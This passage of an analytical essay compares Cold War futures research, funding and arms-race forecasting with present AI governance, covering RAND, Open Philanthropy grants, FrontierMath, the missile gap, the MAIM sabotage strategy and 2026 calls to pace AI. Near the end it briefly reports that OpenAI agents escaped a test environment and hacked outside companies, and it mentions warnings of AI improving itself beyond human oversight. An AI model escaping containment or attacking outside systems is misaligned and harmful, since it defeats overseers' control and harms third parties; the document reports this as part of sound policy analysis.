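Of these exercises, the RAND workshop has the best claim to a documented link with the older futures movement, but the link is indirect. For backcasting, Lempert and colleagues cite two articles by John Robinson, a Canadian researcher who developed the method for energy policy in the early 1980s. One appeared in 1988 in a journal edited by Harold Linstone, who had attended the futurists' Bucharest conference, and the other in 2003 in *Futures*. Robinson wrote for the same journals as the futurists, but this does not show that he learned backcasting from Boulding or Jungk.

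The other organisers took a different approach. *Collective Constitutional AI* draws on deliberative democracy and social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's preferences. EPFL hired Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lot. The Belgian government presented its panel as a continuation of the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU consultation held in 2021 and 2022. Cremer and Kemp take their definition of democracy from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who has written on why large, varied groups can make good decisions.

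These projects share the futurists' belief that ordinary people should have a say, but this does not show that the futurists influenced them. The methods also differ, since an assembly usually begins with experts explaining the present and has nothing like the fantasy phase of Jungk's workshops.

A group close to the older peace movement has also taken up the subject. In February 2026, Peace Magazine published *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, a set of policies that participants had agreed by consensus after five weeks of study. The first policy concerns data centres' use of energy and water. The document's subject and politics would have suited Mankind 2000, though its introduction mentions only study and deliberation, not Jungk or Boulding.

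### Being consulted and deciding

Participants in OpenAI's survey could say how a chatbot should answer, for example by asking for franker answers about politics. The survey gave them no way to address the very different question of whether the company should stop training larger models or train them more slowly. OpenAI had already decided that itself, and it also made the final decision on the changes participants proposed.

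The Swiss assembly was free to raise the larger question. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very worried that AI might become too powerful or impossible to control, and the assembly wrote in its preamble that AI may be developing too fast for politics. Yet none of its 20 proposals would slow development. Members may have thought Switzerland could do little about American and Chinese companies. They may also have been more hopeful by the fourth day.

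*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Because the second question combined two kinds of pause and included a good reason for both, it does not show how many people would support stopping AI research alone. But it does show that the public has views on the pace of development.

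Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that AI must be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replied that nobody had voted to build AGI and that nobody would. In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Bolt (2026) reports that Amodei has admitted that "no one" elected him, while arguing that voters should not decide AI's future.

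Amodei's position has some merit. Nobody voted for the steam engine or the internet either, and an elected legislature can regulate a technology without a referendum on whether it should exist. This approach works well when a government can correct its mistakes later, but much less well if the technology could cause a catastrophe, as Amodei has warned AI could, because a law passed afterwards might be too late.

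Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes letting the public decide through a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity, is independent of governments and AI companies, and could slow AI development. This would address Cremer and Kemp's complaint better than any survey about chatbots, but the assembly's independence would also be its main difficulty. In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population, only about 42 would live in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. If the other members voted for a pause, they would still need the American government to enforce it.

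## Who paid for the work and who carried it over

Nearly everyone who studied the future during the Cold War needed a sponsor, as a global citizens' assembly on AI would. The US Air Force and a few American foundations paid for much of the Cold War work. Since 2015, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) has paid for a large share of research on AI risk, including some of RAND's. There is little evidence that funders dictated results in either period. They had much more influence over which questions researchers asked and who got the money to answer them.

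### RAND's Air Force contract

RAND's early contract let its staff choose many of their own subjects. Schneider calls it "something of a blank check from the Air Force" in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study of bomber bases, was shocked to find RAND publishing research on geometry. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told Schneider in 2023 that this freedom was partly a way to recruit clever people, who then discovered that practical problems were interesting too. But Matheny had also been reading staff memos from the late 1940s to the early 1960s, and many of the writers thought they were "just turning the crank" on analysis that would hardly matter.

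When RAND separated from Douglas in 1948, the Ford Foundation provided its initial capital. H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, chaired RAND's board, directed the 1949 study that set out Ford's programme, and later became the foundation's president. RAND still got most of its money from the Air Force, but Ford later played a much larger part in European futures research.

### How Ford started Futuribles and let it go

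In the 1950s the Ford Foundation wanted to strengthen European social science against Marxism. So did the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals whose ties to the CIA became public in 1967. Andersson traces the idea of using forecasting to influence the world order back to two Congress seminars, in Milan in 1955 and on Rhodes in 1956.

Ford's first hope in France was Gaston Berger, the head of French higher education, who wanted businessmen, intellectuals and officials to think systematically about the future. After Berger died in a car crash in 1960, the Americans turned to two other "men of caliber", Raymond Aron and Bertrand de Jouvenel. De Jouvenel had apparently met Waldemar Nielsen, a Ford programme officer, at the Rhodes seminar. Nielsen suggested a French think tank on the future, and de Jouvenel called Futuribles "the Nielsen project" in his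 private notes.

The funder therefore supplied much of the original question of what would happen to democratic institutions in countries such as France, Britain, Yugoslavia and India. Ford sent de Jouvenel to Poona, India, to set up a second office, and Nielsen tried to create another in North Africa. They hoped that Futuribles would offer newly independent countries a liberal alternative to Marxist planning.

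De Jouvenel soon became more interested in how anyone could know about the future. He dropped his plan for a detailed study of democracy in Africa and Asia and worked instead on the theory that became *The Art of Conjecture*. Ford's staff complained that he had strayed from the purpose of the grant. Ford did not renew the grant when it expired in 1967.

The dates make it uncertain whether Ford cut off de Jouvenel's funding as punishment for doing philosophy. The memo that Andersson cites for the complaints is from August 1962, and Ford kept paying for about five more years. She also notes another historian's suggestion that American interest in France faded after Charles de Gaulle pulled France out of NATO's military command in 1966. Either or both explanations could be right. In any case, Ford's main power over de Jouvenel was to stop paying, because it could not make him write the study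 it wanted.

None of this shows that CIA money reached Futuribles, which Ford funded. But de Jouvenel's American connections were awkward for the World Futures Studies Federation, which had its Paris headquarters at the Futuribles association. Former members told Andersson that they had not known about these connections. Ossip Flechtheim, one of the sharpest critics of forecasting, also had an American patron, the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid him to write a handbook of political science. His book *Futurologie* grew out of that project.

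The Federation had very little money. It relied on hosts such as the Romanian government for its conferences and on UNESCO for some of its members' travel. It had nothing like RAND's contract, which paid people to work on the same problems for years.

### The four-fifths claim

Jungk and Galtung claimed that governments, armed forces and large companies had paid for at least four fifths of futures work. This is hard to check because, in the passage Andersson quotes, they give no count and don't say whether they mean four fifths of the money or of the studies. The two shares could differ greatly. Suppose ten military projects cost $1 million each and 90 other projects cost $20,000 each. The military projects would account for 85% of the money but only 10% of the studies.

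Jungk and Galtung's figure of four fifths of the money may well be too low if futures work includes RAND's systems analysis and Soviet economic planning, but it could be too high if the term covers only people who called themselves futurists. They also left foundations off their list of funders, although Ford and Rockefeller had supported two of the field's founders. Ford was a private foundation, but its aims in France were close to the State Department's. The figure is best read as an informed guess, which they made while arguing for more independent funding.

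### One large donor for AI risk

Open Philanthropy grew out of the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, is still its largest funder. Open Philanthropy's largest early commitment to AI policy was to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explained that security officials often focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races. Open Philanthropy wanted them to have better advice, but it also worried that CSET might prompt harmful regulation too early. CSET's founding staff included people from the CIA, IARPA and Open Philanthropy.

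Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total support for the centre to about $102 million. An article on CSET's website puts the August grant at $42 million and the centre's total funding at just over $100 million. Open Philanthropy had therefore provided nearly all of CSET's funding up to then.

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the forecasting infrastructure. It gave Metaculus $5.5 million to improve its platform and a $100,000 contract for an AI tournament. Open Philanthropy says its grants to the Forecasting Research Institute include $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI.

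Open Philanthropy also produced its own forecasts, whereas Ford had paid de Jouvenel to think about the future without developing a forecasting method like Delphi itself. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built their compute-centric models while working at Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the record of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, investigated its first CSET grant and later recommended gifts to RAND.

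The sums have grown quickly. Alexander Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* adds that it made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks this calendar year, including one of $160 million to a grantee called Resolution.

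Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and now makes its main forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. Forecasters who study AI can still apply, but those who study other subjects, such as elections, may find it harder to get support.

Other donors are growing too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The *Bulletin* could not find a total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants, so outsiders cannot calculate any donor's exact share of the field.

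### Jason Matheny's route to RAND

Matheny is the clearest documented link between existential risk research and RAND. The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny* lists Oxford University, the World Bank and Princeton among his early employers. At Oxford he worked at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In a 2007 paper he argued that reducing even a small risk of human extinction could be very cost-effective, because so many future people would benefit.

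Jason Matheny managed the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters and later became the agency's director. He then founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and became RAND's president in 2022. He was already concerned about extinction when he joined RAND.

He also looked for ideas in RAND's past. He told Schneider that he had once asked Andrew Marshall, who worked at RAND in the 1950s and later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which of RAND's methods had mattered most. Marshall chose war games because they made decision-makers notice their unrealistic assumptions. This is Matheny's recollection of a private conversation, but it connects the early RAND with the man who led it when it began its AGI exercises.

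Open Philanthropy's funding followed Matheny to some extent. In 2019, Open Philanthropy warned that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, but it made the $38.9 million grant anyway. After he moved to RAND, it began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes one of the largest gifts.

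| Date | Amount | Use | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a China centre | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
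| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research, the graduate school and the China centre | Good Ventures |
| No date given | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |

These gifts total $46 million. The relationship began before Matheny's presidency, but on a much smaller scale. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 for a study of marijuana laws, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*.

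RAND relied on Good Ventures for most of its recorded grants but little of its total revenue. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on US tax filings, attributes to Good Ventures $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants recorded between 2020 and 2024, or 79%. These filings leave out government contracts. RAND's revenue in 2024 was $514 million, of which $328 million came from the federal government. Good Ventures gave its $39.3 million over two years, an average of about $20 million a year, or about 4% of RAND's annual revenue. RAND could survive without this donor, though its work on AI might shrink considerably.

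Money that isn't tied to a specific assignment is especially valuable to a research organisation. In 2023, Matheny thought RAND might have as much of this money as in its early years, or more, though it was a smaller share of the budget. He credited foundations and some ambitious projects for the Office of Net Assessment. The gifts gave him a little of the freedom that the Air Force had given his predecessors.

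### RAND and the executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. In December, *Politico* reported that RAND had helped draft the order. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and some RAND employees told *Politico* they worried about RAND's objectivity. Critics feared that a donor concerned with extinction was drawing the government's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

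Members of both parties on the House Science Committee also wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency responsible for much of the government's work on AI safety. They complained that some of RAND's research had not gone through "robust review processes, such as academic peer review". In September 2024 the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee asked RAND to explain its part in the order.

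RAND confirmed that its staff had helped, and defended this as normal advice to government. Its standard answer to the wider criticism is that it discloses who paid for each published study, puts its reports through quality checks, and gives donors "no influence over research findings or recommendations". Sarma and colleagues repeat this answer at the front of their review of AGI forecasting. The quality checks may be strict, but RAND runs them itself, so they don't fully answer a complaint about the lack of outside review.

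The timing of the gifts is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy bought a policy. Matheny had worried about extinction since at least 2007 and knew the White House because he had just worked there, so he would probably have given similar advice without the money. The gifts paid for more people to develop and present such advice, which is a form of influence even if nobody changed their mind.

Critics could also reasonably question Matheny's connection to Anthropic. In 2023 he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He stepped down that December, after the order had been signed, to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

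### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

AI companies also pay for research that measures their own products. In 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Sarma and colleagues report that the arrangement became public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

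Access to the answers matters because a developer could train a model on them and get a score that overstates the model's ability to solve new problems. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this, and that it was holding back some problems as a check. It also admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The secrecy still did harm, since contributors could not decide whether to help OpenAI, and readers of the first results could not take the connection into account.

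Epoch AI later published a lower score for o3 than its sponsor, OpenAI, had announced. OpenAI had reported just over 25%, but Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the version released to the public in April 2025. OpenAI may not have cheated, because it had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the two sets of problems were not identical. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than a model's developer reports.

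### Findings that sponsors did not want

Epoch AI's test is one of several cases in which researchers contradicted the people who paid them. Wohlstetter's team did so by rejecting the Air Force's plan for its bombers. The Gates Foundation spent $575 million on a programme to improve teaching and hired RAND to evaluate it. RAND found no significant effect on students' achievement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament is a milder example. Its superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely, a finding that offers little support for large AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy says it nevertheless gave the institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the tournament.

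These cases show that funded researchers can publish unwelcome results, but not how often they do, because the list would omit any study that a sponsor suppressed or a nervous researcher never finished. RAND's prestige and long Air Force contract also gave it unusual protection in the 1950s. A small research group that needs a new grant every year takes a bigger risk by publishing such results.

### Choosing the questions and the people

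Matheny told Schneider that sponsors "own the question" while RAND owns the results. RAND's staff often argue that a sponsor has asked the wrong question, but the sponsor makes the final choice. Matheny estimated that the staff persuade the sponsor to adopt a better question perhaps a third of the time.

A funder's choice of question can matter more than the answer. Wohlstetter's team was free to reject the Air Force's favourite bases, but all four systems it compared were ways of bombing the Soviet Union, and nobody had asked it to compare bombers with disarmament. In AI research, a donor might pay for ten studies of how to build AGI safely and none of whether to build it. That donor could accept every finding and still determine what policymakers read. Cremer and Kemp made a similar complaint about research on existential risk.

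Donors also choose people. Open Philanthropy wrote that it supported Matheny partly because he "broadly shares our interest" in doing as much good as possible with limited money. This is a sensible reason to trust someone with $55 million, but many such choices can change a whole field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 researchers expect AI to cause a catastrophe and 70 do not. A donor worried about catastrophes funds half of the first group and a tenth of the second. The funded group then contains 15 people who expect a catastrophe and 7 who do not, so 68% of them expect one, compared with 30% of all the researchers. They may all be sincere, and nobody has altered a finding, but a reader who treats their opinions as a survey of experts will overestimate how many experts expect a catastrophe.

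In the donor's defence, people who take a danger seriously are more likely to study it well, and someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to spend a career on its risks. But researchers may then suffer for disagreeing. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over their criticism of the field, and that one of the disputes was over whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is their own account, and it does not show that any funder threatened to do so. Researchers may censor themselves even when a donor would have welcomed the criticism.

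Funders' preferences also affect methods. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast the results of their grants, and its fund promoted forecasting elsewhere. Participatory methods rarely had such a funder. The $5.5 million for Metaculus's platform was more than ten times what Hawaii's legislature gave its Commission on the Year 2000, even after adjusting for inflation.

Gleiberman (2023) goes much further in *Effective Altruism*. She argues that the movement's wealthy backers use warnings about AI to promote the technology they have invested in, because a danger that only experts can manage makes both the technology and the experts seem indispensable. The financial interests are real; Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. But she treats both praise of AI and warnings about it as promotion, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against her theory. The theory also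 does not explain very well why donors would pay for work on slowing AI down or regulating it, which could reduce the value of their investments.

In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger warns against a less sinister version of the problem, the "strategic funder" who thinks he has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. Ford's staff had hoped to use de Jouvenel in roughly this way. The danger may grow as Coefficient Giving makes larger grants and tries to start more organisations itself, since a group that owes its existence to one donor will find it harder to change what it works on.

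Sarma and colleagues propose clearer disclosure of funding, which would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath. Disclosure lets readers discount a study based on who paid for it, but it would do less about which questions get studied, because it doesn't fund the research that donors pass over. More donors would widen the range of questions only if they disagreed about what was worth studying.

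## Arms races and forecasts that change events

Some assumptions go unexamined because funders and researchers share them. People often trace two of these to the Cold War. One is that the future is a contest between two great powers, and the other is that a forecast describes events without affecting them. American intelligence officers relied on both in the late 1950s, when they forecast more than 100 times as many Soviet missiles as the Soviet Union turned out to have.

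### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND had already shown how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. A few hundred intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) might be enough, so the number of Soviet missiles now mattered a great deal. That November, a presidential panel named after RAND's board chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, warned of the danger.

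The official forecasts changed sharply over the next four years. The historian John Prados describes the first forecast in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The second and third come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the fourth comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

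| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1957 | One or a few | 1961 |
| December 1957 | 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |
| Historians' later figure | 4 | 1961 |

The forecast made before Sputnik was roughly right. Even the corrected range of September 1961 was too high, but the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he thought it was too low. He estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and expected them to have 250 by mid-1963.

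Part of the error came from an earlier mistake about bombers. At a 1955 air show, Soviet pilots kept flying the same planes past Western observers, who counted them again on each pass. American analysts came to expect 500 Soviet bombers by 1961, until CIA economists worked out that Soviet factories could not build nearly that many. The journalist Fred Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that analysts then decided the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead and kept the figure of 500.

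The analysts also had very little evidence. American spy planes could not cover most of the places where missiles might be, so the analysts decided that finding none did not mean there were none. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. For most of the period they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Defense Department first introduced figures for how many the Soviet Union would *probably* build in January 1960.

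Asking more experts did not solve the problem. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, but they had the same poor evidence, so, like RAND's bomb experts, they could easily have shared an error. The Army's representative often argued for lower estimates. Kaplan says people discounted such arguments because the Army had no long-range missiles and stood to gain nothing from a race to build them.

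The Soviet leaders had in fact decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. They also needed money for housing. The historian Tim Naftali describes the Politburo discussing whether apartment blocks should have five floors or six, at a time when balconies were collapsing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid the shortage of missiles by boasting that his factories turned them out "like sausages". He also had a spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs who could read the intelligence estimates, so he could find out whether the bluff was working.

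In 1961, satellite photographs showed that Soviet claims of a large missile force were a bluff, though some Air Force officers were slow to accept this. Kaplan describes slideshows in which they pointed to a medieval tower in Siberia and suggested it might contain an ICBM.

### What the false gap did

President Eisenhower could not easily refute the alarming numbers without revealing how his spy planes collected information. In early 1960 Senator Stuart Symington asked Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, to divide 36, roughly the number of missiles the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have, by 12, roughly the number the United States had. Dulles did so, and by Prados's account the next day's *New York Times* reported that he had conceded a Soviet lead of three to one. The United States never actually had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during these years.

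John F. Kennedy made the missile gap part of his campaign for president. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that officials withheld the facts from him until he took office. In a later secret recording, Kennedy jokingly counted himself among those who had spread the "myth".

The United States then built 1,000 ICBMs anyway. The dates make the bad forecast a poor explanation by itself. Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes a conversation from December 1962, more than a year after the correction, in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it". He was worried about uncertainty in the estimates. Naftali adds that politicians feared the blame if the Soviet Union began a large programme later and overtook them. The false gap helped create a demand for missiles that continued after everyone in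 charge knew the gap was false.

### How a forecast changes what it forecasts

Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts. In an arms race, each side arms against what it expects the other to have, and the other side responds. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon".

Suppose the United States builds 200 missiles plus 80% of the Soviet number it expects, and the Soviet Union then builds 100 plus half of the American number. (These figures are invented.) If American analysts forecast 500 Soviet missiles, the United States builds 600 and the Soviet Union builds 400. If they forecast 4, each side builds just over 200. The forecast of 500 therefore turns out to be only 25% too high, but about half of the 400 Soviet missiles exist because of it. To be exactly right, the analysts need a forecast *F* that is still true after both sides have reacted to it:

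*F* = 100 + 0.5 × (200 + 0.8*F*)

which gives about 333. A Brier score or any other measure of accuracy would reward the analysts for that forecast without showing how much of the result they had caused.

Correcting a forecast can also change events. In October 1961 the deputy defense secretary announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Naftali argues that Khrushchev, who could no longer bluff about missiles, tried to frighten the United States by applying pressure around the world, which led to the Cuban missile crisis. This is one historian's interpretation, and Khrushchev had other reasons for putting missiles in Cuba. But it is a good reason not to assume that an accurate forecast will calm tensions.

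Moore's law is a case where reflexivity was useful. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the period to two years. Chipmakers and their equipment and materials suppliers have to be ready for each new generation at about the same time, so they needed a common schedule. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used Moore's law as the baseline for its planning. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to the predicted pace would fall behind.

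The penalty for falling behind was large. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of components by 32 in a decade. A company that took two and a half years for each doubling would multiply it by only 16, leaving its chips with half as many components as its rivals'.

However, a shared schedule is not enough to make a forecast come true. RAND's 1964 space forecasts also relied on a timetable, but that timetable failed when the US government stopped paying. Chip companies could keep to Moore's law because physics allowed it and customers kept buying better chips.

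Forecasts of AGI might work in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI, and that pessimistic ones may slow it down. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. An investor may put money into AI because the latest model is impressive, without having read a forecast.

### A nuclear strategy for superintelligence

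*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, applies Cold War deterrence directly to AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no major power could safely let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival might dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might die if it lost control of the system. They therefore expected other states to sabotage the project before it was finished.

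Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They thought the threat could keep the peace if governments made these steps clear to each other and built data centres far from cities. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and make the United States less dependent on chips from Taiwan. They opposed a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence because China would probably notice it and respond.

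Parts of the comparison are sound. Large data centres are expensive, easy to spot and hard to defend, and a government that fears a rival's lead has a strong reason to interfere with them. But nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, defined it as the ability to absorb a full nuclear strike and still destroy the attacker's society. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and he thought that if 400 of them got through, fewer than one in five, they would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry.

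Sabotage has to work much more reliably. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of noticing a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, and a 60% chance of stopping it if it does. The attempt succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58

or 58%, which would not deter many governments. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a saboteur can try again, and that a project may take years. But each failed attempt also teaches the other side how to protect itself.

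Detecting an attempt to build superintelligence may be the hardest part. Satellites can count data centres, as they could count missiles, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The most important advance might also be a better algorithm that needs no new building. There is also less time to correct a wrong forecast. The United States took almost four years to correct its forecast of December 1957, whereas in the fastest models of automated AI research, several years of progress happen in a few months.

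During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and decided when to fire them, but private companies train the leading AI models, mostly to sell them. A government might not know what its own companies are about to achieve, so it might be unable to reassure a rival. But companies publish research, release products and employ people who talk to journalists, so they are in some ways less secretive than the Soviet Union was.

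It is also unclear what would count as an attack, or as a reason for one. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but a ruined training run could result from sabotage or a programming error. In RAND's crisis exercises, players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. Companies also improve their models continuously, and there is no obvious point where an ordinary product becomes a bid for world domination.

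A mistaken forecast could therefore do more harm under MAIM than it did in 1957. Suppose that 5% of large foreign AI projects are real bids for superintelligence, and that intelligence analysts correctly identify 90% of these but also raise a false alarm about 10% of the others. (Again, the figures are invented.) The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

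so about two alarms in three are false. In 1957 a false alarm led to more missiles, but under MAIM it could lead to the bombing of a data centre.

### Does AI 2027 make a race look inevitable?

*AI 2027* describes such a race, in which a joint committee of company and government representatives keeps using a dangerous AI system partly because China is close behind. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, objected that such a detailed story by people with a reputation for good forecasts makes the events look almost inevitable. In Jessica's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast interview, Huang said she had looked for points where people could change the outcome and found few. She said everything depended on a committee that might vote six to four either way. She thought the scenario underrated international coordination, and said a friend who worked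 in AI safety had found it depressing.

According to Huang, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy. They hoped the scenario would not come true, and thought people would understand policy proposals better once they had seen where events were heading by default. He preferred a broad public discussion to a few powerful people controlling events behind the scenes, and he did not expect to influence events very much.

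The last point in his reply is the weakest. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a *New York Times* interviewer that he had read the scenario. A reader in Vance's position could conclude that the United States should seek an agreement with China, or that it should hurry to stay ahead. The story supports both conclusions, because the race causes the disaster but the Chinese threat in it is real. Publishing the recommendations with the scenario, as Huang wanted, would at least have shown such readers which lesson the writers intended.

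Still, a warning has to describe the danger, so if Kokotajlo and his colleagues believed that a race was the most likely outcome, leaving it out would have been misleading. Huang's complaint is strongest against the story's form, because two endings give readers very few futures to consider. Jessica, the interviewer, raised a related danger with a Cold War comparison: people who start out believing that a country wants to escalate will see each of its actions as proof, and their response may then cause the escalation.

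### The calls to pace AI in 2026

Warnings about a race can also help slow it. In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began asking for a slower pace, and many cited the automation of AI research as a reason.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, and called for a coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jack Clark and Chris Olah.

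They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as saying that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

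Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this pressure as a prisoner's dilemma, an idea based on a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The second column of the table gives invented payoffs to one company in such a game. In the third column, any racing also brings a 10% risk of a catastrophe worth −10 to everyone.

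| What the companies do | Payoff without the risk | Payoff with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| This one races, its rival slows down | 4 | 2.6 |
| This one slows down, its rival races | 0 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.1 |

Without the risk, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both slowed down. With the risk, a company that expects its rival to slow down does better by slowing down too (3 versus 2.6). But if it expects the rival to race, it should still race (−0.1 versus −1). A believable warning can therefore make an agreement worth keeping, but each company still needs evidence that the other is keeping it. This is a good reason to ask for monitoring tools before a pause.

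Forecasts clearly contributed to the letter. The think tank IFP divides the letter's argument into three claims, the first being that companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less certainty about how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. The letter does not show which forecasts the signatories had read, and they also had first-hand knowledge of the technology. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios reports that this shook Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said afterwards that the company might have to pace development.

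In September, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the pace at which they improved their models. His reasons were similarly mixed. The first, how fast AI had advanced since roughly that summer, was an observation rather than a forecast. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers supported him but policymakers' reactions were mixed. In a September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to agree on a common pace.

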